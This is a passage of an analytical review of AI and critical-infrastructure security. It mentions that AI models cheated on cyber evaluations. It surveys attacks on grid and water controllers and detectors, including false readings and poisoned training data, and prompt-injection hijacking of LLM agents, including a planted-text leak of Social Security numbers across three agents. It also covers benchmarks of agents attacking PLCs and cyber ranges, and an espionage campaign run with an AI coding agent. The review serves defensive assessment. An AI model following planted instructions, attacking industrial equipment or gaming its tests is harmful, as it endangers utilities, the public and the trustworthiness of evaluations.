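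Of the four sectors, water allows the most time to correct an error but has the fewest staff to do it. A wrong setting made at 2 a.m. may take six hours to empty a tank, but a utility with one operator may not notice until later that morning. For a small utility, an alarm that reliably wakes someone up could help more than a better model. Large nuclear plants have both crews and separate safety systems, so an agent that advised their staff would probably be the least dangerous use in these sectors, even though the worst possible nuclear accident is the most serious.

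Microreactors, batteries and satellites are all deployed as fleets of nearly identical machines that a few people control remotely, although they are usually assigned to different sectors. The protection built into each machine can work perfectly and still not protect the system as a whole. For example, the electronics that stop a battery from catching fire won't stop 600,000 healthy batteries from switching off in the same second.

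The safety layers also differ in how easily an attacker could reach them. A satellite's safe mode is software that its operator can usually update by radio, and many inverter makers can update their products over the internet. Someone who took over the update system might be able to change the protection along with the controller. They could not use it to change a float switch with its own wiring or a limit on how much fuel a reactor contains. Operators have a better case for giving an agent more freedom when the final protection cannot be changed by a software update.

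## Experiments in which the agent is attacked

Researchers have measured how often attacks succeed against learned controllers, intrusion detectors and, more recently, LLM agents. Most used simulators, recorded data or imitation office software. The results vary greatly with what the researchers let the attacker know and change.

### Grid controllers with false readings

A learned controller that switches grid lines relies on readings of generation, demand and power flow. If an attacker falsifies the readings, the controller may choose an action that suits the false readings but not the actual grid.

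In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested attacks on an AI controller in a small standard model of a power grid with 14 connection points. The attacker could alter the controller's readings but not the grid itself. It didn't know how the controller worked inside, but could query it and see how it scored each possible action. The results are averages over 35 simulated runs of up to 28 days each.

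| Source of the false readings | Controller's reward and survival time, compared with no interference | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults, with a 20% chance of a new one at each step | Above 90% | 6 |
| Calculated shifts of up to 10% at every step | Above 90% | 2 |
| An attacker trained to choose what to falsify and when | Below 30% | 53 |

Small calculated errors had little effect on this controller, though they can make an image classifier fail. The trained attacker did far more damage. It could wait for a moment when a wrong decision would do harm, and it could replace readings with zero or a very large number. The experiment doesn't show how much each advantage contributed. That matters because grid operators already run software that looks for impossible readings, and a zero on a line that was heavily loaded five minutes ago is fairly easy to spot. An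 attacker who had to stay hidden would probably do less damage than the trained one did, though one who kept to 10% shifts and timed them well might do more than the table suggests.

The controller is also meant to recommend actions to a human dispatcher. In the simulation, its actions took effect directly, so nobody could reject a strange one.

Earlier experiments had more alarming results. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an attacker to disconnect power lines, which cut the performance of competition-winning controllers by more than 90%. But disconnecting lines at random also did severe damage. On a larger grid, one of the winners normally lasted 738 steps before a blackout, but only 55 when lines were disconnected at random, so much of its weakness did not depend on a clever opponent.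 An attacker who can disconnect power lines at will also has little need to fool a controller. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) tested false readings instead, and its attacks overloaded lines for more than 8 hours of a 24-hour test.

The main response has been adversarial training, in which the controller practises against an attacker. Ideally, the designer would solve

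$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\theta'}\,J(\theta,\theta')$$

where $J$ is the controller's expected reward, $\theta$ its settings and $\theta'$ the attacker's. That means finding the controller that does best against its own worst enemy. Pan and colleagues solved an easier problem. They trained one attacker, froze it and retrained a controller against it. The new controller did better both under attack and in normal operation, but they left the full contest, in which the attacker keeps learning too, for later work.

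*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) proposes similar training for voltage controllers, with a limit on how far the attacker can shift each reading. The limit matters because a controller trained only on shifts of 10% has not been trained to handle a reading that drops to zero.

### Detectors at water plants

Much of the research on water plants concerns anomaly detectors, programs that learn the pattern of normal readings and raise an alarm when it changes. An attacker who can fool the detector has more time to do harm. Many of these experiments use data from SWaT, a small working treatment plant in Singapore built for security research, or from WADI, a related testbed for water distribution.

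*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) reports that altering 4 of WADI's 82 sensors cut the share of attack readings that a detector caught from 68% to 12%. One version of the attack needed no knowledge of the detector's internals, and the researchers also ran their attacks live on a real testbed. A cruder attack, replaying old, normal readings, set off more alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the data, because the replayed values no longer matched the rest of the plant.

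This suggests that a detector should compare sensors with each other, and many newer ones do. Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, showed that such comparisons also give an attacker a way in. They assumed that the operator had fully protected the most important sensor and that the attacker could alter only a few others. The attacker knew which sensors the detector treated as related. Across three datasets, the detectors' F1 score fell by 36% to 50% on average. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are genuine, with recall $R$, the share of attacks caught:

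$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An attacker can also corrupt a detector before it goes into service. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) added recordings of attacks to the supposedly normal SWaT data used to train 11 detectors. They added between 1% and 10%, and kept the data for setting alarm thresholds clean. Four of the detectors show the range of results.

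| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Lowest F1 after contamination | Attack readings missed even with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that reads sequences (LSTM autoencoder) | 0.88 | 0.44 | 20% |
| Comparison with the most similar past readings (KNN) | 0.85 | 0.20 | 23% |
| Simple statistical summary of the readings (PCA) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 31% |
| Random splitting of the data (isolation forest) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 42% |

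The neural network reached its lowest score with only 1% contamination. An operator who picked the detector with the best test score would have picked one of the most fragile. The isolation forest's score did not drop, but it missed 42% of the attack readings even without contamination, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose it. PCA looks like the best compromise of the four detectors.

The worst collapses may be exaggerated. Ozbek and colleagues split the recordings at random for most of the detectors, so the contaminated training data could include moments just before or after a test moment in the same attack. A detector that compares new readings with similar past ones would then find a near copy of the attack labelled as normal, which wouldn't exist for a new kind of attack. However, training data can be contaminated without anyone tampering with it. Staff at the Polish heating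 plant, who mistook an attack for an engineer's error, could easily have stored that day's data as normal operation.

Checking training data against physics catches some of these cases. If a tank's level rises while its inlet is closed and its pump is off, something is wrong with the data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) tested such rules on 35 recorded SWaT attacks, and nine rules covered 20 of them. A stricter selection of five rules missed even a 10-hour attack that drained water between stages of the plant, because none of the five compared those stages. Such rules can't detect an attack in which every reading is physically consistent.

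### Reactor models and spacecraft

Nuclear researchers have tested models that replace slow physics simulations and could estimate conditions in places where no sensor fits. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, attacked four models of a heat exchanger, each with 102 inputs and a normal error of about 1.5%. The attacker could query the model and change up to ten inputs, keeping each within its usual range.

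The largest errors ranged from 37% to 63%, depending on the model. Random changes of the same size rarely had much effect. With up to three inputs altered, the most vulnerable model's output shifted by more than 30% in 94.5% of attacks but in only 1% of random trials.

Roy and colleagues stress that the attacks can escape detection, but this is mainly true of the milder ones. When the attacker changed one input, every successful attack passed a standard statistical check on the model's output, but none caused an error above 40%. The check caught at least 72% of the successful attacks when the attacker could change three or more inputs.

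Even a perfect model would show some of these errors, because Roy and colleagues measured how far the output moved from the model's own answer to the true inputs. A perfect model's output would also move if an attacker falsified the water speed, since pressure loss rises roughly with the square of speed. Moving the speed from the bottom to the top of the attacker's range, from 4.25 to 4.77 metres per second, would change the real pressure loss by about 26%. A better model wouldn't remove that part of the error, but a second sensor might. A second model of a different design could help with the rest, since attacks made for one model worked on another at most 36% of the time.

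*Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023) describes an older experiment that included more of the plant, with a learned control system connected to a simulated reactor through a real PLC. The attacker was an insider who understood the system thoroughly and had physical access during an outage. After the insider corrupted the training data, one version of the system overestimated the flow in a steam generator by 210 kilograms per second when conditions were changing. The component that detects malfunctions was almost unaffected, so the control system could have acted on the wrong figure as if the plant were working normally.

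False live readings could also make the simulated reactor shut down, which is expensive but is the right response when something looks wrong. Spirito and Lamb concluded that relief valves, emergency water injection and the second steam generator would compensate for the bad decisions, and that an attacker would have to defeat the safety systems too before the fuel was at risk. The journal version, *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems*, compares a hand-tuned system with an automatically built one and presents their similar results as proof that neither is inherently more secure, although one testbed and one reactor design can't prove that.

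Other nuclear studies measure how well detectors find false data. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) used operating data from a test loop at Argonne National Laboratory and 15 attack scenarios. The best detector had an average AUC of 0.785, which means it gave a random attack sample a higher alarm score than a random normal sample 78.5% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and a neural network in the same study scored 63.6%. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) inserted false data into recordings from a research reactor so that the reactor seemed to be shutting down while it was still running. Testing on recordings is safe, but it can't show how staff would have responded to the false shutdown.

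The best-known experiments on spacecraft concern navigation by camera. In 2023, Wang, Aouf and colleagues attacked a neural network that estimates the position and orientation of a nearby satellite, which a spacecraft needs to know to dock with it. They made small changes to the images and built a second network to detect these changes. The detector was right 99.2% of the time in simulation and 96.3% on images from a laboratory model. Both figures are for one standard type of attack, which the detector had trained on. To carry out such an attack, an attacker would need a way to change images inside the spacecraft. The experiment did not test the software that plans a satellite's manoeuvres, which an attacker might disrupt more easily with a false collision warning.

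### How often attackers hijack LLM agents

Prompt injection experiments give the attacker much less access. Usually they can only plant text where the agent will read it.

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, published tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Specialists then developed new attacks for this model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time. The agent was the same in both tests, so the 11% mostly reflected how little effort had gone into attacking it.

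The institute also repeated attacks, and the average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. The 80% rate therefore shows that the attack kept failing on some tasks however often the testers repeated it.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a larger test, held as a public competition. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 agents break their rules, some through planted text and some by talking to the agent directly. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 30. Nearly every agent broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

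An agent's vulnerability to attack depends partly on the model it is built on. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models it tested. CAISI is an American agency with a stated interest in American AI leadership, so it would be useful for another organization to repeat the comparison. But the choice of tests alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

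### A leak through several agents

Many companies use a coordinating agent that divides work among specialised agents. Xu and colleagues rate the risks of interaction between agents as one of the least developed areas of research. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a small system of this type with a coordinator, an agent that searches a personnel database and an agent that sends email. The database had a public table and a private one, which contained Social Security numbers and was accessible only to privileged users.

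This attack is another example of the confused deputy problem, this time involving three agents. The attacker wasn't a privileged user, so the access control would have blocked a direct request for the private numbers. Instead, the attacker planted text in the public table and waited for a privileged user to ask an ordinary question. The database agent read the text, fetched the private numbers with that user's access and passed them on with a request to email them out.

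Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials per model, using ten planted texts in two versions. In the harder version the attacker didn't know how the database was laid out. A trial counted as a leak only if the right data reached the attacker's address.

| Model behind the agents | Questions per leak, layout known | Questions per leak, layout unknown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
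| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | One leak in 1,500 trials | No leaks in 1,500 trials |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks in 1,500 trials | No leaks in 1,500 trials |

Keeping the layout secret helped, but not enough to rely on. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked nothing in 3,000 trials, which would normally put the true leak rate below about 0.1%, but that limit applies only to the same mix of attacks. In a system without the email agent, when the planted text asked for the data to be copied into the public table instead of emailed, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked it once in every 78 to 500 questions. Naik and colleagues suspect that its training had made it sensitive to suspicious email addresses in particular.

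With Claude Sonnet 4 as coordinator and GPT-4.1 mini running the other agents, the system leaked once every 6 to 16 questions. The weaker agent paraphrased the planted text, so the suspicious wording never reached the coordinator. A system in which a careful model supervises cheaper ones may therefore be only about as secure as the cheaper models.

Naik and colleagues point out that even one leak per 500 questions would expose a company of 100 people within about five days, if each person asked one question a day. But the chance of a leak in that time is about 63%, assuming every question leads the agent to the planted text. Somebody might also notice the attacks, because they reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy on users' ordinary questions from at least 92% to between 62% and 78%.

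The study used a fixed set of handwritten attacks and tested no defences beyond access control. All five models date from 2025, so the rates shouldn't be applied to newer ones. The way the attack passed through the system is likely to stay relevant for longer.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

A defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may still fail against attacks designed specifically for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers redesigned their attacks for each defence, using automated search and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

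These attackers had plenty of computing power and many attempts, and often knew exactly how the defence worked. An outsider sending emails to a water utility would have fewer of these advantages, unless the utility used a commercial product that the attacker could also buy. A defence that thousands of organisations will share should be tested against a well-informed attacker.

Some defences don't depend on the model recognising an attack. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. The planner sees only the user's request, and the reader can't use tools. An ordinary program tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses of it. The system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with a guarantee that planted text couldn't trigger a forbidden action, while an undefended agent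 completed 84%.

Losing seven percentage points is reasonable in exchange for a guarantee. But someone has to write the rules, and any action they forget to forbid is still possible. The guarantee also doesn't cover false data, such as a wrong tank level in a contractor's report.

### What carries over to a plant

AgentDojo and OMNI-LEAK gave their agents access to email, payments, bookings and personnel records, but not to a PLC, a satellite link or a military system. Injecting instructions should work much the same way in those systems, because a maintenance report reaches the model as text, just as a customer's complaint does. But a bad pump setting does harm only if it gets past any safeguards between the agent and the water, whereas a stolen Social Security number does harm as soon as the attacker receives it.

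Suppose that planted text hijacks the fictional utility's agent once in 20 attempts, that the gateway lets through one harmful setting in 10, and that staff or a float switch stop nine out of 10 of those. Multiplying the three gives

$$0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0005$$

or one success in 2,000 attempts. But an attacker who learned the gateway's limits would send only settings that it accepts. The middle factor would rise to 1, and the overall rate to one in 200. The float switch would still work, because knowing about it doesn't help an attacker who can't reach it.

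The effect of human operators is harder to calculate. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) surveyed real incidents and concluded that manual intervention had so far prevented contamination. A simulation without operators omits this defence, so it probably overstates the harm from slow attacks with visible effects. It may understate the harm when false readings also reach the operators' screens, because staff who believed a false low reading might override a controller that was acting correctly.

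Experiments often leave out safety systems too. NucNet reported a live demonstration in which computers in Idaho calculated movements for a control rod in an Indiana research reactor, while the reactor's own safety controls could override them. Nobody attacked that system, but its layout would suit a security test. Researchers could falsify the inputs to the remote software and record which bad instructions the safety controls blocked and which they allowed. The allowed ones would matter most, because a reactor can stay within its safety limits and still run badly for weeks.

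The attacker's initial access needs the same scrutiny. Someone who can alter four sensor readings at a water plant has already entered its network and may be able to command the pumps directly, in which case fooling the detector only delays discovery. An attacker who plants text in a maintenance report may never have had access to the network, so a 5% hijacking rate by this route could be more worrying than a 90% success rate for an insider with physical access.

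## Experiments in which the agent is the attacker

In 2026, university researchers, security companies and the British government tested how well agents work as attackers. The most detailed industrial test started with the agent already inside the plant's network, so it skipped what may be the hardest part of a real attack. But it measured whether an intruder can push a physical process into a harmful state and hold it there, which tests on office networks can't measure.

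### Why an accepted command may do nothing

An agent that reaches a PLC can often get a command accepted, because many PLCs don't check who sent it. The command may still have no effect on the plant. Picture a water tank with a surface area of 100 square metres and a water level one metre below the rim. The level changes according to

$$h(t) = h(0) + \frac{1}{A}\int_0^t \bigl(Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}}\bigr)\,ds$$

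where $h$ is the level, $A$ the surface area, and $Q_{\text{in}}$ and $Q_{\text{out}}$ the flows in and out. Suppose an intruder starts a pump that brings in 50 cubic metres an hour more than the town is using. If the control program switches the pump off a tenth of a second later, the tank has gained at most 1.4 litres and the level has risen by about a hundredth of a millimetre. To overflow the tank, the pump has to run for two hours.

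A command can also change a value that the control program never uses. Or it can change the right value so little that the controller compensates, or so much that protective logic stops the pump. An attacker who wants to do damage therefore has to understand the process as well as the network. Stuxnet's creators had to prepare for one kind of plant long before they attacked it. An agent would be a new kind of threat if it could learn enough about an unfamiliar plant during the attack.

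### PLCBench

For PLCBench, Zhou and colleagues connected four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers to four simulated processes: a single tank, a heater, an evaporator in which both level and temperature matter, and a set of four linked tanks. Agents built on five models each attacked all 16 combinations three times, for a total of 240 runs. Each agent had the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and some live readings, and it could take up to 100 actions in an hour. The researchers first confirmed that each process stayed safe for an hour without interference and that the harmful goal was achievable.

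A run counted as a success only if the process stayed in the harmful state for 30 consecutive seconds. Scoring applied fixed rules to separate recordings of the network, the PLC and the process, so an agent's own claim of success didn't count.

| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the service through which the PLC communicates | 191 |
| Read data from the PLC | 142 |
| Sent a change that the PLC accepted | 141 |
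| Changed a value that the process depends on | 137 |
| Held the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

In 98 runs the agent failed to read the PLC. All but two of these failures involved the same two PLCs, each of which agents could read in only 12 of 60 runs. The researchers can't say exactly why, because the PLCs differed in several ways. Agents that could read a PLC could almost always change it too, but the researchers had deliberately left these PLCs open to changes.

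An awkward protocol should not be treated as a defence. On one of the two difficult PLCs, agents found the service every time but failed to read any data in 48 runs, and in 40 of those they were still trying when they ran out of actions. When the researchers ran all four processes on a software controller with one common protocol, the agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs.

The overall success rate of 31.3% is an average over very different models.

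| Model | Successful runs, out of 48 | Combinations with at least one success, out of 16 | Combinations with three successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

GPT 5.5 succeeded in 79% of its runs, and the other four models together succeeded in 19% of theirs. The 79% figure is more useful to defenders, who have to plan for the best model an attacker can get. GPT 5.5 succeeded in all three attempts in only nine of the 16 combinations, but it succeeded at least once in every combination, which is enough for an attacker who can retry unnoticed.

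Another 62 runs failed after the agent had changed a relevant value. Success at this stage depended on the process under attack. On the single tank, 25 of the 34 runs that got this far succeeded. On the four linked tanks, only 11 of 33 did, because the agent had to overfill one tank while keeping another between two levels. When the researchers gave agents more detailed readings in a matched set of 90 runs, the success rate after a relevant change rose from 44% to 64%. An intruder who can see the operators' data is therefore more dangerous than one who can only send commands.

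### What PLCBench counts as harm

The harmful states in PLCBench are milder than the phrase "physical impact" suggests. On the single tank, the goal was to keep the level above 85%, while the protective logic stepped in at 90%. The heater's goal began at 130°C, and its protection acted at 135°C. Zhou and colleagues present these gaps as weaknesses in the protection, and sometimes they would be, but an engineer who sets a limit at 90% has presumably decided that a tank can stand at 86% for 30 seconds. A float switch near the rim would have prevented a flood, though the agents would still have met their goal.

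The evaporator is better evidence for their view. When the level was high, its protection adjusted the flows but not the heater, so an agent could keep both the level and the temperature high. Designers who check one measurement at a time can easily miss a dangerous combination that an agent trying many settings may find.

The experiment favoured the attacker because it had no operators, had no safety system separate from the PLC, and used only one controller at a time. But other choices worked against the agents. Their instructions forbade them to reprogram the PLC or to keep sending commands in a continuous loop, and the researchers counted a model's refusal to take part as a failure. A criminal would ignore such rules and look for a model that doesn't refuse. The experiment can't show which of these biases is larger.

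### Booz Allen's industrial laboratory

Booz Allen, an American consultancy that works mainly for the US government, tested a longer attack route in its own industrial laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective across eight scenarios. The models adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment within minutes. They got from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

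The time of 16 minutes is the most useful part of this result, because PLCBench gave its agents that access. A small water utility with one operator on call might not have read the first alert within 16 minutes. However, the laboratory was isolated from other networks, and a real company network could be larger and more confusing, or better defended.

A perfect score shows that the agents could do the tasks, but not where their abilities end. The failures in PLCBench show fairly precisely where each model got stuck. Moving a piece of equipment is also easier than keeping a process in a harmful state while its controller counteracts the change. In PLCBench, 40 runs disturbed the process for five seconds but then failed to sustain the full goal.

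Booz Allen also sells protection against the threat it measured. Two months earlier, its separate study *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concluded that a leading model could carry out a complete attack on a real network by itself. Alongside that study, the company introduced a product that lures attacking agents towards decoys, according to ExecutiveBiz. It also called for enforceable deadlines for critical infrastructure operators to show they are ready for AI attacks, and such deadlines would bring it customers.

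Few universities can afford an industrial laboratory, while companies that sell security have good reasons to build one. These companies have little incentive to publish tests in which the agents failed, so the published results probably lean towards success, though that does not make them false.

### A controller used by water utilities

Researchers at the security company Forescout used Anthropic's Claude to adapt an existing attack on one programmable logic controller (PLC) to work on a different model from the same manufacturer. Two trade outlets reported on the experiment on 1 September 2026. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that water utilities use such controllers. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the work took hours and ended by permanently disabling the device.

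This result is narrower than PLCBench's or Booz Allen's. Professional researchers directed the work, started from an existing attack, and targeted a device in their possession. The result shows that a model can reduce the effort an expert needs, but not that an agent can attack a waterworks alone.

The cost matters because operational technology varies widely. An attack written for one controller often fails on another, and adapting it used to require scarce specialists. Many plants have been protected because their systems were too unusual to be worth that effort. If adapting an attack costs only a few hundred dollars, this protection weakens, especially for small utilities, which have few other defences.

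The experiment left the PLC inoperable, which would be enough for an attacker who wanted to stop the pump. An attacker who wanted to control the pump quietly would have failed, because the PLC could no longer control anything and staff would notice. The utility would need a spare PLC and a technician to install it, much as Viasat had to replace its customers' modems.

### Planning attacks on paper

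The security company Frenos tested how well models could plan, but not carry out, an attack on an industrial system. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes nearly 17,000 tests of 10 models. In 2,520 of these, a model received information about possible targets and had to assemble all the steps needed to reach a given objective.

| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
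|---|---|
| The three best | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| The strongest foreign model with downloadable weights | 36.2% |
| The strongest American model with downloadable weights | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made 252, and chance would shift a 90% result by only about four percentage points either way. The gaps between models are therefore real differences on this test. But Frenos didn't name the models, so nobody else can repeat the comparison or find out why some models it called frontier models did so badly.

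A plan that scores well could still fail in a real plant. The information about the target may be out of date, a device may not respond as its manual says, or a process may settle back to normal. The agents in PLCBench met these problems while they worked and could change course, but a model that only writes a plan gets no such feedback. For the same reason, a model with a mediocre score might do better if it could test its ideas as it went.

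Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the company had used a fairly simple setup and that better tools around the models could have improved their scores. Booz Allen likewise argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk. Both companies gain from a larger threat, but the point is sound, and PLCBench supports it because the same models did much better with more detailed readings.

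Thomas also said that AI "doesn't have the problem with patience". An agent inside a plant's network could spend weeks studying it, which a human intruder might find too tedious or expensive. Neither Frenos's test nor PLCBench, which has a one-hour limit, measured what an agent could do with that much time.

### The British government's industrial range

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish without help. One of them, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system.

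In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had failed to complete Cooling Tower. The model got stuck in the parts of the range that represent ordinary office IT, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it could handle industrial equipment. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of 10 attempts.

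Three successes in 10 attempts show that the task is possible, but the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The test was also entirely simulated, without the commercial controllers that stopped many runs in PLCBench.

### Company networks

The institute's other published results concern company networks without industrial equipment. Its range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

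The newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of 10 attempts. This may be an improvement, but if both versions had the same true success rate of 45%, a gap that large would appear about a quarter of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that these skills increasingly come from general progress in programming and autonomy, rather than from training aimed at hacking. If so, developers can't prevent models from gaining these skills just by leaving hacking out of the training.

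The AI Security Institute acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive software, and that an agent was not penalized for setting off alerts. The Last Ones also had a weak route that its designers had planted for the agent to find. For its next test, the institute took advice from the National Cyber Security Centre and built a harder range with no such route.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a new range, Zero Energy, which imitates the office network of a company that does sensitive research. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in a row suggest a true success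 rate on this range of at least 78%.

Besides applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its ranges before. A successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An attacker with $10,000 could make about 60 attempts at $168 each. The five hours in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, was the time of the fastest run, not a typical one.

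Zero Energy also made some things easy for the agents. It had automated security controls but no security team watching. A setup error gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they still had no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users, so the agents had fewer ways in but also less to search. The institute had turned off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions, so the results show what the models can do for someone who has bypassed those safeguards or never faced them.

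Anyone can run a model with downloadable weights without its developer's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that two leading models of this kind performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. With the same lag, anyone could run a model with Astra's abilities sometime in 2027, but the institute cautioned, when discussing earlier advances, that the lag may not hold after a sudden jump. One of the two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, came last in PLCBench.

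The same index reports that the institute found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A model that cheats might reach its goal through a flaw in the test that no real company's network would have. This is a reason to be cautious about any single score, even a perfect one.

The Astra models still cannot break into every system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. An agent can apparently break into a well-built small network every time and still fail at most of the hardest individual problems, perhaps because an attacker needs only one weak point to get into a network.

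### Which results apply to real plants

The table puts the industrial tests first. A dash means that the published summary gives no detail.

| Test | Starting access | Equipment | Active defenders | Separate safety system | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLCBench | Network connection to the PLC | Real PLCs, simulated processes | None | None | Universities in China and Britain |
| Booz Allen | A breach at the network's edge, in at least one scenario | Real equipment in a laboratory | – | – | A consultancy that sells cyber defences |
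| Forescout | A PLC in the researchers' possession | One real PLC | – | – | A security company |
| Frenos | Information about the target | None; written plans | Not applicable | Not applicable | A security company |
| Cooling Tower | A foothold in the network | Simulated | None | – | UK government |
| The Last Ones | A foothold in the network | Simulated company network | None | Not applicable | UK government |
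| Zero Energy | Inside the network, without passwords | Simulated company network | Automated controls, no staff | Not applicable | UK government |

PLCBench and Booz Allen's test are the most relevant to real plants, because in both the agents acted on unfamiliar industrial equipment. They justify assuming that an agent with a network path to an unprotected PLC can disturb the process the PLC controls, but not that the 31%, 79% or 100% figures would hold in a working plant with operators and a separate safety system. Forescout's result applies to attackers who already have some expertise, and Frenos's applies to the preparation before an attack.

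The Last Ones and Zero Energy contain no pumps or valves, so their results don't show that an agent can damage a plant. The results do matter to a plant if its office network leads to its control network, or if losing the office network would make the company stop work, as happened at Colonial Pipeline. Constantin reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, which is sensible advice for a utility's office too.

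The results also suggest that the situation could change quickly. Mythos Preview's first attempts at Cooling Tower failed in the office part of the range, and the Astra models have since beaten a much stronger office network. An agent that gets through the office network more often should reach the industrial equipment more often. Its effect on that equipment is less certain, because better hacking doesn't make water rise faster or stop a controller from correcting the water level.

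Multiplying Zero Energy's success rate by PLCBench's would give a poor estimate of the chance of a complete attack, because the tests used different models and unrelated networks. PLCBench also gave its agents the PLC's address and live readings, which an intruder arriving from the office network would have to find.

Counting only successful attacks may also understate the danger to old equipment, since Sabin points out that even a failed attack could interrupt an essential service. The PLC that stopped working in Forescout's experiment is one example. An inexperienced attacker with a mediocre agent might never hold a tank at 86% for 30 seconds, but could still break the controller by trying. *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and other agencies warned in August about such attacks outside the laboratory.

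## Reported attacks by AI agents on infrastructure and government

Attackers have used AI against governments, energy companies and other infrastructure operators since at least 2025. In some cases the AI only wrote tools for people to use, while in others it assisted people during an intrusion or carried out most of the intrusion itself. Nearly all the reported harm is stolen data and compromised accounts. As of early December 2026, no public case shows an autonomous agent causing physical damage. Attackers disrupted some American water supplies in the summer of 2026, but apparently by simpler means.

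### An espionage campaign in 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each campaign.

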